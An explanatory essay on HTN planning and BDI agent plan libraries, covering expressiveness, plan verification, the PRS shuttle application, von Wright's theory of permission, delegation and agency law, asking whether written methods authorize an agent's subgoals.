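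- It can then take c. The solution cab begins with c, and in acb and bca the agent takes c immediately after a and b respectively, so neither action destroys c's preconditions.
- The goal holds at the end. If c affects a fact, then c has the last word on it in abc, as it does in bac. If c does not affect it but b does, then b has the last word, as it does in acb. If only a affects it, the order makes no difference.

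So abc must be a solution too. A classical designer who wanted to forbid that one order would have to change the actions themselves.

In the other direction, Erol and colleagues show how to turn any classical problem into an HTN problem with the same solutions, apart from a dummy step at the end. For the travel domain, the designer would write a single compound task, Act, and eight methods. Seven of them replace Act with one of the seven actions followed by Act again, and the eighth replaces it with the dummy step, which does nothing. The initial task is Act, with the constraint that At(SF) must hold afterward. Any executable sequence that ends in San Francisco has a decomposition, including hitchhiking. The methods exclude no plan that a classical planner would accept, so a plan can have a written decomposition even if the designer did not select its steps.

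Erol and colleagues also proved that HTN planning is strictly more expressive than classical planning. The solutions of an HTN problem can form any set of sequences that a context-free grammar generates (one in which each rule replaces a single symbol, like the grammar above). The solutions of a classical problem always form a regular set, a simpler kind that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. Erol and colleagues used this result to argue against some researchers' view that HTNs are only an "efficiency hack". The result also bears on whether methods are advice or rules. Methods like those for Act add no restriction to the actions, but the method for three knocks restricts which plans count as solutions, which advice about search cannot do.

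Because of this extra expressive power, no algorithm can determine, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists. Erol and colleagues proved this by writing each of two grammars as a set of methods. The initial network contains a compound task for each grammar, and the planner may interleave their steps. Preconditions force the two tasks to take turns, so that the first produces a letter and the second must match it before the first can continue. A plan exists exactly when the two grammars can generate a string in common, and it was already known that no algorithm can decide this for every pair of grammars.

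A planner that tries all decompositions will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may search forever if there is none. This does not happen in propositional classical planning, because there are finitely many states and a plan never needs to visit the same state twice. An HTN task may require returning to an earlier state, as a round trip does. Whether a plan exists becomes decidable if methods never lead back to the same task, or if every task network has a fixed order. The travel domain meets both conditions.

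### Checking a plan and tracing its steps

Simulating a classical plan's actions in order quickly shows whether the plan achieves its goal. Checking an HTN plan also requires establishing that the methods could have produced it. Behnke and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that a correct answer is easy to confirm but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in all cases. It remains NP-complete when actions have no preconditions or effects, when methods never lead back to the same task, and when decomposition goes only two levels deep.

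Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024) show in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* that the difficulty can arise even without compound tasks. Suppose the agent may freely interleave several independent chains of steps, each with a fixed order, and every step is one of only two actions. A reviewer who sees a long sequence of these actions has to work out which chain each step belongs to. A step that seems to fit one chain may be needed in another, and the reviewer might discover this only much later in the sequence. Brand and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete too.

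Checking a plan is much easier when every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order. Behnke and colleagues point out that the problem then amounts to parsing a sentence with a context-free grammar, which takes polynomial time. The travel domain has this fixed ordering, and a reviewer can easily see that boarding, buying a ticket and getting out make up a Gobybus.

For harder domains, the planner can supply the decomposition along with the plan. When Höller and colleagues proposed a competition for HTN planners, they required each planner to output both, because verifying the plans without the decompositions might take too long. A decomposition can be recorded as a tree. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) uses one to show how an initial task network is refined into primitive tasks. The assigned task is at the top, the actions are at the bottom, and a method connects each compound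 task to its subtasks.

The record must also match each step of the plan to an action in the tree. Behnke and colleagues prove that a list of the decompositions is not always enough, because matching steps to tasks is itself NP-complete when the plan is partially ordered and many steps have the same name. With the matching included, the reviewer only has to check that each replacement follows a written method, that the plan respects the ordering constraints, and that the agent can execute it.

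For the bus plan, the record would look like this.

| Item | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Travel(Phx, SF) | The assigned task |
| Gobybus(Phx, SF) | A method for Travel |
| Getin(bus, Phx) | The method for Gobybus |
| Buyticket(bus) | The method for Gobybus |
| Getout(bus, SF) | The method for Gobybus |

A reviewer who wants to know why the agent bought a ticket can trace the purchase up to Gobybus, then to Travel, then to the assignment. In a classical plan, the reviewer could look for a causal link from the purchase to a later step, but the original travel domain has none. The decomposition shows which rule requires the ticket, but not why the designer wrote that rule. A rule can also be so permissive that tracing a step to it is of little use. Under the methods for Act, a reviewer could trace hitchhiking to a written rule just as easily, but that rule allows the agent to take any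 action.

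## How BDI plan libraries limit what an agent will try

A BDI agent picks its written plans one at a time as it acts, whereas an HTN planner finishes its plan before the agent takes the first step. The BDI agent's plan library therefore limits which steps it will try and what it can do if a plan fails halfway through.

### Plan rules and the execution cycle

In *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes*, de Silva (2017) writes a plan rule as

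e : ψ ← P,

where e is the trigger, ψ is the context condition and P is the body. The trigger here is a goal, although many BDI languages also let a change in the agent's beliefs trigger a plan. The agent may start on the plan only if it believes that the context condition holds. The body can contain actions, tests, changes to the agent's beliefs, and subgoals that trigger further plans.

The travel domain needs four rules. The context conditions are additions, because the HTN methods for this domain have none.

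| Plan | Trigger | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the bus | Travel(Phx, SF) | At(Phx) | Subgoal Gobybus(Phx, SF) |
| Choose the train | Travel(Phx, SF) | At(Phx) | Subgoal GobyTrain(Phx, SF) |
| Bus journey | Gobybus(Phx, SF) | At(Phx), have(money) | Getin(bus, Phx), Buyticket(bus), Getout(bus, SF) |
| Train journey | GobyTrain(Phx, SF) | At(Phx), have(money) | Getin(train, Phx), Buyticket(train), Getout(train, SF) |

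The agent then repeats the following cycle:

1. An event arrives. It may be a goal from the principal, a subgoal from a plan already under way, or a change in the agent's beliefs.
2. The agent finds the *relevant* plans, whose triggers match the event.
3. Among these it finds the *applicable* plans, whose context conditions it believes to hold.
4. It adopts one applicable plan. An adopted plan is called an intention, or becomes part of an existing one.
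5. It chooses an intention and takes the next step. If the step is an action, the agent executes it. If the step is a subgoal, the subgoal becomes a new event.

Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, explain that the interpreter in PRS, one of the earliest BDI systems, only matches beliefs and goals against the conditions written in its plans. It draws no further conclusions, which keeps its reactions fast. An agent that believed it had a twenty-dollar bill would not conclude that it had money unless a separate plan made that inference.

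Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, interpret a plan rule as a claim that its body is a reasonable way to achieve a goal when the agent believes the context condition. On this reading, a plan library records know-how, and a rule can be good know-how even if no one has permitted the agent to use it.

Yadav and Sardina also show how much a library can restrict an agent. In their model, a BDI agent must be executing one of its plans at every moment. In their example game, a player starts at a depot, with a piece of gold at the next location, and can win by fetching the gold before its opponent does. If the designer leaves out the plans for picking up gold, the player cannot fetch it, although picking up gold is still a legal move. Their logic lets a designer check for such gaps by comparing what the agents could achieve with any legal moves to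 what they could achieve with only their plans.

The travel library has the same gap as the HTN methods, so an agent without money will not hitchhike. Some BDI agents can call a planner when the library fails. But in most BDI systems the agent does not compute its own plans, as Agiollo and Omicini (2025) note in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*.

### A failed plan and its replacement

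Suppose the agent has money and the principal assigns Travel(Phx, SF), but the bus turns out to be full.

| Event | Relevant plans not yet tried | Applicable plans | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assigned | Choose the bus, Choose the train | Both | Adopts Choose the bus |
| Subgoal Gobybus | Bus journey | Bus journey | Tries to board and fails |
| Bus journey failed | None for Gobybus | None | Gives up Gobybus, so Choose the bus fails too |
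| Travel still not done | Choose the train | Choose the train | Adopts Choose the train |
| Subgoal GobyTrain | Train journey | Train journey | Boards the train, buys a ticket and gets out in San Francisco |

The agent recovers because the library contains a second plan for Travel, and because it is still in Phoenix when the first plan fails.

By default, PRS makes only one attempt at each plan that could achieve a goal, counting the same plan with different details filled in as a different plan. Trying a failed plan again might work, for example if the next bus has a free seat, but Georgeff and Ingrand point out that the system rarely has enough information about the world to predict this. Designers can change the default with *metalevel* plans, which are plans about how to handle other plans, such as one that makes the agent wait for the next bus.

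PRS also keeps to a plan once it has adopted it. An agent that has chosen the bus will not switch to the train, even if it learns that the train is faster, unless a metalevel plan intervenes. Georgeff and Ingrand accept this drawback because an agent in a fast-changing environment cannot keep reconsidering all its decisions.

### The difference that looking ahead makes

Plan rules closely resemble HTN methods. *Hierarchical Planning in BDI Agent Programming Languages* (Sardina, de Silva and Padgham, 2006) used this similarity to add planning to BDI agents, in a language called CANPlan. The main parts of the correspondence, as de Silva summarizes it, are as follows.

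| BDI agent | HTN planner |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | State |
| Action | Primitive task |
| Subgoal | Compound task |
| Context condition | Constraint on the state |
| Plan body | Task network |
| Plan rule | Method |
| Plan library | Set of methods |

The main difference from an HTN planner is that a BDI agent starts acting before it has decomposed the rest of its task. It can therefore reach a dead end that the planner would have avoided.

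For example, suppose the bus accepts only cash, the train also accepts cards, and the agent has only a card. The designer has made have(cash) a precondition of Buyticket(bus), but the bus plan's context condition still requires only have(money). An HTN planner that tries the bus first will backtrack and return the train plan.

A BDI agent that tries the bus first actually boards it. When it cannot buy a ticket, the bus plan fails, and the agent looks for another way to travel. The plan for choosing the train requires the agent to be in Phoenix, and it no longer is. The agent could still execute Getout(bus, SF), which requires only In(bus), but the only plan containing that action starts with boarding in Phoenix and includes buying a ticket. The agent therefore has no applicable plan left, even though one more action would achieve At(SF).

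All of the agent's actions so far came from a written plan. But the designer wrote boarding and paying as parts of one journey, and the agent has only boarded. Even if writing the method authorized the agent to board the bus, it did not obviously authorize boarding without paying afterward. With a complete HTN plan, this problem arises only if something goes wrong during execution.

The designer could prevent this dead end by adding have(cash) to the context condition. CANPlan offers a more general solution, in which the designer marks part of a plan body, P, as Plan(P), and the agent executes P only if it first finds a complete decomposition that works. With Plan(Travel), the agent would take the train. De Silva considers looking ahead especially useful when actions are irreversible, use up important resources, or take much longer than planning. Looking ahead only helps with problems the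 planner can predict, though. If nothing in the domain represents whether the bus is full, the planner will send the agent to the bus even if it is full.

De Silva also shows how to translate HTN methods into plan rules for CANPlan. Some HTN constraints, such as the requirement to keep the bus ticket until the end of the journey, have no direct counterpart in CANPlan, so de Silva has the agent record each action it executes and the series of decompositions that led to it. This record resembles the decomposition tree of an HTN plan, so a reviewer could use it to trace an action back to the task it served. An agent that looks ahead with the translated rules is guaranteed to follow what de Silva calls the "operational guidelines" in the original methods.

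### Approved procedures on the space shuttle

The claim that a library authorizes its subgoals is most plausible when an organization has approved the procedures before anyone encodes them. The best-known application of PRS comes close to this. Developers used PRS to handle malfunctions in the space shuttle's reaction control system, a set of jets that control which way the shuttle points. Astronauts dealt with these malfunctions by following written procedures. *Development of an Expert System for Representing Procedural Knowledge* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1985) reproduces several of these procedures, which consist of tests to perform and switches to set depending on the results.

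Georgeff and Ingrand, in *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, report that their plans contain most of these procedures "much as they appear" in the shuttle manuals. One plan deals with excess pressure in a propellant tank. Helium flows into the tank through regulator A or regulator B, which normally keeps the pressure at about 245 pounds per square inch (psi). If regulator A fails and the pressure rises above 300 psi, the following happens:

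- An alarm triggers a plan that checks whether the pressure really is too high.
- The belief that it is too high triggers a second plan, whose subgoals include closing the valves for both regulators. The valve for B is already closed, so PRS only asks an astronaut to close the valve for A.
- PRS concludes that regulator A has failed and adopts the subgoal of switching to B, which triggers a third plan.
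- An astronaut opens the valve for B but waits until the pressure falls below 300 psi before putting it under computer control. Otherwise the computers would close it again.

NASA had a formal process for approving such procedures. Its *Malfunction Procedures* (1988) has an "approved by" block for a section head, and according to the title page, the Crew Procedures Control Board controls changes to the document. The *Flight Data File 2102 Workbook*, a NASA training manual, explains that the Mission Operations Directorate develops and validates the procedures crews carry on board. NASA therefore very likely approved the procedures before the researchers encoded them.

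If so, the authority came from NASA's approval, and the researchers who wrote the plans only carried it over. They could have encoded a procedure of their own in the same format, and PRS would have followed it too. NASA had also approved the procedures for trained astronauts, and permission for an astronaut to follow a manual does not automatically extend to a program. The researchers did not have to settle whether it extended to PRS, because they tested PRS on a simulator and did not yet consider it reliable enough for space operations. Their design also left the switches for an astronaut to move.

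The library also contained material that did not come from the manuals. In one test, a pressure sensor jammed at 170 psi while another sensor on the same tank correctly showed 245. The low reading set off an alarm, and the manual's procedure for low pressure required a value for the tank's pressure. Without further guidance, PRS might have averaged the two readings and reported 207 psi. To prevent this, the researchers added a metalevel plan that puts certain safety checks first, including the check for faulty sensors. With this plan in place, PRS ignored the jammed sensor and recognized the false alarm.

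Permission to carry out a step in an approved procedure had limits. Georgeff and Lansky explain that astronauts also had to obey separate flight rules while carrying out the procedures, and that mission control had to be advised before any test firing of the jets. The order of the steps mattered too. For one malfunction, the crew had to open a set of valves after connecting the jets to another propulsion system, and skipping this step could have been catastrophic. NASA's approval of a procedure therefore did not necessarily cover a single step performed on its own.

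According to Georgeff and Lansky, the manuals had no appropriate malfunction procedure in about 10 to 20 percent of cases. Mission controllers, engineers and astronauts then had to devise a test from first principles, so NASA evidently allowed these people, at least, to act without a written procedure. PRS could not devise such tests, and Georgeff and Lansky considered the reasoning required beyond any automatic system of the time. Balduccini and Gelfond's *Model-Based Reasoning for Complex Flight Systems* later described a decision support system for the same part of the shuttle that finds plans from a model of its wiring and plumbing, even when several components have failed.

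### Plans with unstated purposes

A written procedure sometimes omits the reasons for its steps. Georgeff and Lansky mention that a shuttle procedure might have an astronaut check a second valve switch only because it is next to the first. The designer of a PRS plan can record such information in a comment. In the comment on the plan for opening and closing valves, the designer warns that the plan is not for putting a switch under computer control. But PRS selects plans by their invocation conditions, so the warning helps only people who read it.

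The purpose of a whole plan may be missing as well. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) discusses plans that respond to an event rather than a goal. In one example, an agent makes tea when it registers thirst. In another, a robot returns to its charging station when its battery is low. The robot's designer presumably wants to keep the battery above some level, but that goal remains "in the mind of the designer" and does not appear in the plan, so the agent has no record of it.

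This makes it harder to interpret a plan as permission to do something for a particular purpose. Suppose the designer of the travel agent wants it to be able to get to San Francisco even if there is a bus strike, and so adds a plan for buying a train ticket whenever the agent learns of one. A strike begins after the principal has canceled the trip, and the agent buys a ticket anyway. The agent has stayed within the plan if it permits buying a train ticket whenever there is a bus strike, but not if it permits buying one only so that the agent can make its trip. The library doesn't specify which of these the designer meant.

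A permission can be valid without a stated purpose. If a company lets its employees go home early when it snows but gives no reason, they are still allowed to leave. The missing purpose causes trouble mainly when the trigger applies but the designer's reason for writing the plan does not, as with the canceled trip.

Event-triggered plans also make it harder to trace authority back to the principal's assignment. Georgeff and Ingrand note that PRS can adopt plans that are not means to any end it already intends. If the agent buys a train ticket because of a strike, a reviewer can trace the purchase only to the plan and the event. The principal may never have assigned a goal that the purchase serves. Any authority for it would then have to come from the plan itself or from a standing instruction outside the library.

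Bordini and colleagues propose that every plan should have an explicit goal, and that designers should put each reaction to an event inside a plan for the goal it serves. In the travel domain, the response to a strike would go inside a plan for Travel. The agent would then buy a train ticket only while it was trying to travel, so canceling the trip would also cancel the response. Each plan can also have a goal condition, and the agent drops the plan once it believes the condition is true. Bordini and colleagues mainly want to make agent programs easier to organize and reuse. For instance, a tea-making plan that only thirst can trigger can't be used when there is another reason to make tea. But their proposal would also make it easier to check whether a step still serves the purpose the designer included it for.

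Naming a goal does not fully solve the problem, because plans for different purposes can share a subgoal. Bordini and colleagues observe that a plan library is usually a collection of plans with no structure to show which top-level goal each plan belongs to. Suppose a designer writes a plan for the subgoal Gobybus that buys tickets with the company's money, intending it only for business trips. If a colleague later adds a plan for weekend outings that also uses Gobybus, the agent will buy those tickets with the company's money too.

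## What it means for a subgoal to be authorized

The planners described so far do not represent authorization. They separate solutions from non-solutions, and neither category shows whether anyone gave permission for a step. Philosophers of norms, computer scientists who study delegation, and lawyers have each worked out part of what permission involves.

### Strong and weak permission

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) distinguishes *strong* permission, where a rule allows something, from *weak* permission, where no rule forbids it. In its example, a set of rules lets people keep a cat or not, as they like, but doesn't mention bobcats. People therefore have strong permission to keep cats but only weak permission to keep bobcats.

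The distinction between weak and strong permission goes back to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who at first treated permission as merely the absence of a prohibition. He gave up this view in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), because nobody can list every possible act. People keep inventing new ones, and a lawgiver who has never heard of tobacco cannot have decided whether to allow smoking. An act is weakly permitted if the authority has not forbidden it. It is strongly permitted if it is not forbidden and the authority's rules deal with it. This roughly means that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it, although a strong permission can also follow logically from other rules without the authority noticing. Von Wright did not count weak permissions as norms.

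One practical difference is that a strong permission can make an exception to a prohibition. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, mention the sign "No admittance. Authorised personnel only" at a building site. They also discuss an Australian law on consumer credit, which they write as two rules:

- ⇒_O ¬CreditActivity
- CreditLicence ⇒_P CreditActivity

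One rule prohibits everyone from engaging in credit activity. Another permits anyone with a license to engage in it, and takes priority over the first. A weak permission could not override the prohibition, because it exists only where there is no prohibition.

Weak permission can also arise by accident. In another of their examples, one rule bans vehicles from a park and another requires vehicles to enter in an emergency. If nobody has specified which rule is stronger, the logic derives neither obligation, so an ambulance has weak permission to enter and weak permission to stay out, even though nobody decided to allow either.

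It is less clear what else a strong permission covers. Governatori and colleagues ask whether an act is strongly permitted if it follows logically from another strongly permitted act. The travel domain shows why this is difficult to answer. Riding the bus with a ticket entails riding the bus, but if permission to ride with a ticket implied permission to ride the bus in any way, it would also cover riding without a ticket.

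Strong permissions also differ in how much the authority commits to. Von Wright calls a permission a *toleration* if the authority only promises not to interfere. It becomes a *right* if the authority also forbids others to interfere, and a *claim* if the authority orders someone to make the act possible. For example, a constitution might give every citizen a right to work, but a citizen nobody will hire can't use it unless someone has a duty to provide a job. Authorizing an agent to buy a ticket usually requires only toleration. The principal agrees not to object to the purchase but doesn't promise that the bus will have a free seat.

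Von Wright never settled whether permission is a separate kind of norm or a prohibition on interfering. Philosophers still discuss the question, most recently in *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024). On either view, a strong permission exists only if someone gives it.

### Two default rules

No set of rules mentions every act, so people often add a default for the rest, such as permitting whatever is not forbidden or forbidding whatever is not permitted.

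The stricter default leads to a contradiction if it applies to refraining as well as acting. Suppose no rule permits an agent to take the train and no rule permits it to refrain. The default would then forbid both, and the agent would break a rule whatever it did. Von Wright points out that the contradiction disappears if the default applies only to acts, because the agent may then always refrain from an act that nobody has permitted.

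In a later chapter, *Norms of Higher Order*, he suggests that the two defaults suit different kinds of acts. It seems natural to let people do whatever the rules do not forbid in ordinary life, but to let officials make only the rules they have permission to make. For example, a city magistrate's power to set speed limits does not include the power to set taxes. The stricter default still needs an exception for the highest authority, because otherwise it would forbid that authority from issuing the default itself.

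Planning from actions alone resembles the permissive default, since hitchhiking counts as a solution unless the designer removes it. HTN planners and BDI agents resemble the strict default, because a plan needs written methods or plan rules to support it. Kambhampati and colleagues' approach can mix the two by letting the designer declare the methods complete for some conditions and not for others. They compare this to a database in which a missing fact counts as false only on topics that the database covers completely.

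However, a planner can behave as if a default rule were in force even if nobody adopted the rule. Von Wright treats "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" as a permissive norm, which a legal system may or may not contain. A planner's solution criterion only determines which plans it returns. If a company replaced its HTN planner with a classical one, hitchhiking would become a solution, although nobody at the company had changed their mind about it.

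The resemblance is also imperfect for both kinds of planner. Classical domains of the kind used here contain preconditions and effects but no prohibitions, so every action is weakly permitted within the domain, though the principal or the law may still forbid it. An HTN planner excludes more than the strict default does. If its task is Travel, staying in Phoenix is not a solution, whereas the strict default always lets an agent refrain. The planner's methods specify how to perform the task rather than list permitted acts.

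### Open and closed delegation

A principal can also give more or less detail about how to do a job. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) call a delegation *closed* if it specifies the task completely, so that the other party only has to execute it, and *open* if it specifies it incompletely, for example by naming only the result. Many levels lie between these, and the travel domain contains assignments at several of them.

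| Assignment | What it specifies | What the agent decides | Kind of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal At(SF) | The result | Which of the seven actions to take, and in what order | Open |
| The task Travel(Phx, SF), with its methods | A journey by bus or train, with a ticket | Whether to take the bus or the train | Intermediate |
| The task Gobybus(Phx, SF), with its one method | Three steps in a fixed order | Only the details of execution | Closed |

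A compound task can be as open as a bare goal. For example, the methods for the task Act, from the earlier translation of classical planning, allow any action at any point.

Falcone and Castelfranchi assume that a principal who delegates a goal always delegates at least one action that would achieve it, even if the principal doesn't know which action that is. The principal also delegates the work of finding a plan and sometimes of choosing between plans. This makes sense when the principal doesn't know how to do the job, or lacks information that is available only on the spot, such as whether the bus is full. Even closed delegation leaves something open, because whoever carries out a step has to monitor and adjust what they are doing.

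An assignment can also leave open when to act. If a principal says "buy a train ticket if there is a bus strike", the agent only has to check for a strike. If the principal says "buy a train ticket if it seems necessary", the agent must also decide what would make a ticket necessary. BDI plans are closer to the first instruction because they have written triggers and context conditions.

Falcone and Castelfranchi define open and closed delegation by what each party believes about the assignment, and the parties may disagree about which kind it is. A principal who asks for Travel without having seen the methods might believe the choice of means is entirely open. The designer, who wrote those methods, knows the agent will only take a bus or a train. The table therefore describes what the planner can do with each assignment, which may differ from what the principal thinks they have delegated.

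A client who leaves a choice open may still object to some of the options. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that a client *entitles* a contractor to do something when both know that the client is committed not to oppose it or be astonished by it. They describe contractors who try to be more helpful by doing more than the client asked or by changing the client's plan. Clients often expect this and have entitled the contractor to do it, explicitly or implicitly. But sometimes the contractor's role or status does not allow it, and the client objects even though the contractor meant well.

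### Express and implied authority

In disputes about how far an open assignment reaches, lawyers in the United States often refer to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006). It summarizes the law on one person (the agent, such as an employee) acting for another person (the principal, such as an employer). Under section 2.01, an agent has *actual authority* for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that "the principal wishes the agent so to act". That belief must rest on something the principal communicated to the agent by words or conduct.

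Under Section 2.02, this authority covers acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and also acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* calls authority to do what the principal expressly directed *express* and authority to do the necessary or incidental acts *implied*. An agent asked to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but not a gaming console. Someone hired as an auctioneer may accept bids, because auctioneers normally sell goods that way.

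The law recognizes implied authority because, according to Lumen Learning, agents with only express authority would need their duties described in so much detail that there would be no efficient way to use them. Someone who asks a colleague to fix a car's brakes, for example, doesn't want to specify which way to turn the wrench. People who write methods have the same difficulty describing every step.

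An act can achieve an authorized objective without being incidental to it. In one of Open Casebook's exercises, a family that owns land together authorizes one member to settle a lawsuit with a tenant who cuts timber there. Giving the tenant the land could achieve this, since the tenant might happily drop the lawsuit in exchange. But a reasonable person would probably want to consult the rest of the family first, because the land may be worth far more to them than winning the dispute.

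An agent that knows what the principal meant by an instruction must interpret it that way. Otherwise, the test under section 2.02 is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the instruction in context. The relevant time is when the agent decides how to act, which may be long after it received the instruction. DeMott (2015) explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that the agent must interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes, and that the principal can send new instructions along the way.

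All of this assumes an agent that can understand what someone wants. A symbolic planner compares formulas and has no beliefs about what a reasonable person would conclude. DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement, argues in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because it is not a person that can have rights and obligations. The law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions unexpectedly, the user cannot compare it to an employee who went off on a private errand.

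We can still use the legal standard to judge a planner's steps from outside. We can ask whether the person running the planner had authority to have it take the step, or what a competent human assistant with the same assignment could reasonably have concluded. The assistant's conclusion may differ from what the planner calculates. In the original travel domain, means-ends search produced no subgoal of buying a bus ticket, but a human assistant whose principal said "take the bus" would understand that this includes paying the fare.

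### Four conditions for an authorized subgoal

Taken together, this literature suggests that a subgoal is authorized if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone expressed a grant of permission.
2. That person had the power to give it.
3. The grant covers this step in these circumstances.
4. The grant is still in force, so nobody has withdrawn it.

Weak permission does not meet the first condition, expression, because it can exist without anyone having done anything. A private wish does not meet it either. If a principal would be glad for the agent to take the train but has never told anyone, that wish gives the agent no actual authority under section 3.01 of the Restatement, which requires a manifestation from the principal to the agent. Similarly, in *Norms and Existence*, von Wright requires an authority to use language or other symbols to make a norm known to the people it applies to. He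 also distinguishes letting someone act without being aware of it from knowing that they might act and choosing to tolerate it, and he regards only the second as giving permission. An expressed grant does not have to list every step, since implied authority can cover some of them, but the grant has to come from something the principal said or did.

**Power.** A grant of permission has little effect if the person who gave it had no right to. A traveler can authorize an agent to spend her money on a ticket, but only the bus company can permit the agent to ride for free. Within an organization, the power to give permission usually comes from someone higher up. Von Wright calls a norm that allows someone to issue other norms a *competence norm*. He calls a norm *valid* if there is permission to issue it and *invalid* if a higher norm forbids issuing it. For example, a company might let its travel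 office approve bus tickets but forbid it to approve flights. If the office approves a flight anyway, the approval exists and employees may act on it, but it is invalid.

Such permissions can be traced back to someone who did not need permission, such as a traveler deciding about their own trip. This chain matters when people delegate work, as Tate's building experts did. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so. The ability to write something into a planning domain is technical and does not by itself give the designer a place in the chain.

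Von Wright lists several components of a norm that help to identify the limits of a permission, including what it permits, who may do it, under what conditions and on which occasions. For example, a manager might allow one employee to buy one train ticket on Monday if there is a bus strike. That permission does not cover buying the ticket on Tuesday, or on Monday if the buses are running.

Sometimes a permitted step has a further effect that the permission does not cover. In Open Casebook's example, a photographer authorizes a business manager to endorse and deposit checks from publishers. From what the photographer has said, the manager believes that this authority does not extend to making other agreements. Under a notice on the back of one check, whoever endorses it releases all claims against the publisher. The manager endorses and deposits it. The manager clearly has authority to deposit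 the money, but not to release the claims, because the manager does not believe that the photographer wants this. To tell whether a permission covers a planner's action, we may likewise have to check the action's effects as well as its name.

**Continued force.** A principal can withdraw a permission, and under section 3.10 of the Restatement the withdrawal takes effect when the agent has notice of it. If a principal cancels a trip and a human assistant buys the ticket before hearing about it, the assistant still acted with authority. For a planner, notice could require the cancellation to reach the program or the person running it, though the Restatement was written for persons and does not settle this.

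Authority can also end without a message from the principal. Under Section 3.09, it ends when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the assistant learns that the conference in San Francisco will not take place, it should at least ask before buying the ticket. A planner cannot detect this change if its domain contains At(SF) but not the conference.

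A subgoal that fails one of these conditions is unauthorized but not necessarily forbidden. Employees need no permission for many things they do at work, such as humming. When they act on the principal's behalf, however, Section 8.09 requires them to stay within their actual authority, so by default they may not spend the principal's money or sign contracts without it. Implied authority keeps this default workable. Using other people's property also normally requires permission, so authorization matters a good deal for riding a bus but hardly at all for choosing which foot to board with.

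### Safety, legality and morality

Authorized steps can still cause harm. Suppose an engineer with the power to approve procedures tells an astronaut to open a valve whenever a gauge shows low pressure. The gauge jams at a low reading, and the astronaut, who has no reason to doubt it, opens the valve and damages the tank. The step seems authorized even if the engineer never meant to cover a broken gauge, because the instruction referred to the reading and the astronaut understood it as any trained person would. The damage happened because the procedure was unsafe.

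Whether a step is legal depends on yet another authority. Suppose a company tells an employee to hitchhike to San Francisco along a road where hitchhiking is illegal. The company has authorized the trip under its own rules and could hardly discipline the employee for going. But it cannot suspend the traffic law, and under section 8.09 the employee has a duty to follow only lawful instructions. Von Wright's account of validity allows for this kind of disagreement, because one authority may permit what another prohibits. Calling a step "authorized" is therefore incomplete unless we say who authorized it. A step can also be legal without being authorized, as when an assistant with permission to buy a bus ticket uses the same account to buy a first-class train seat.

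It is hardest to judge whether an unauthorized step is also morally wrong when the step does no harm. Suppose a principal gives an assistant the password to an email account so that it can find a bus booking. While looking, the assistant reads an unrelated personal letter, but it tells nobody and never uses what it learned. The principal is no worse off and will never find out. Reading the letter was neither necessary nor incidental to finding the booking, so it was unauthorized. People can agree on that and still disagree about whether it wronged the principal. Some would say it did, because the principal had a right to decide who reads their mail, while others would find it hard to say what was wrong with an act that hurt no one.

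## Does writing a method authorize the subgoals in it?

Anyone who thinks that a written decomposition authorizes its subgoals is relying on four premises:

1. Every step in the plan comes from a written method.
2. Writing a method gives permission for its steps wherever the method applies.
3. Whoever writes the methods speaks for the principal.
4. Permission for each method extends to every combination of methods.

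If all four premises are true, an agent that buys a ticket as part of Gobybus has its principal's permission to buy it. The premise about where steps come from is true of ordinary HTN planners, and of BDI agents that rely only on their libraries, because neither can take a step that no method or plan contains. The other three concern what the designer meant and whom the designer was acting for, which a planner's solution criterion can't settle.

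The best support for the argument comes from de Silva and colleagues, who read a plan library as describing behavior the programmer "deems acceptable". They add that such libraries generally encode non-functional requirements, which concern how a system does its job rather than what it achieves. Paying the bus fare seems to be such a requirement. It does nothing to get the agent to San Francisco, so the designer presumably included it because the agent ought to pay. The designer also knew that the agent would follow the method, and so has little basis for objecting when it buys a ticket.

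But the same paper describes a plan rule as encoding a "reasonable strategy" for a task, so the rule provides know-how rather than permission. Even if the programmer finds the behavior acceptable, it isn't authorized unless someone with the power to permit it has expressed that permission.

### Physics, advice and permission

Whether writing a method authorizes its subgoals depends on what the designer used the method for, and planning researchers have disagreed about what methods are for. Höller and colleagues trace part of this disagreement through the International Planning Competition, which began in 1998. Its standard language, PDDL, was meant to separate a domain's *physics* from *advice* to the planner. Planners were supposed to use only the physics, so that the results would reflect the quality of their general techniques. The second and third competitions had a separate track for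 "hand-tailored" systems, which could use extra advice for each domain. This fit the view at the time that hierarchies were a way to speed up planning.

In 2019, Höller and colleagues proposed a new competition track for HTN planners and insisted that every planner use the same methods. They argued that if each team brought its own, the competition would measure the ingenuity of whoever wrote them. On this view, the methods are part of the problem's definition, because planners with different methods would be allowed different solutions and so would be solving different problems.

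Neither physics nor advice amounts to permission. One way to tell what a set of methods is doing is to imagine deleting it and planning with the actions alone:

- If the methods were advice, the planner would accept the same plans as before but might take longer to find one.
- If they described physics, the planner would start returning plans that could not work. This would happen in the transport domain where only the methods keep track of the trucks' locations.
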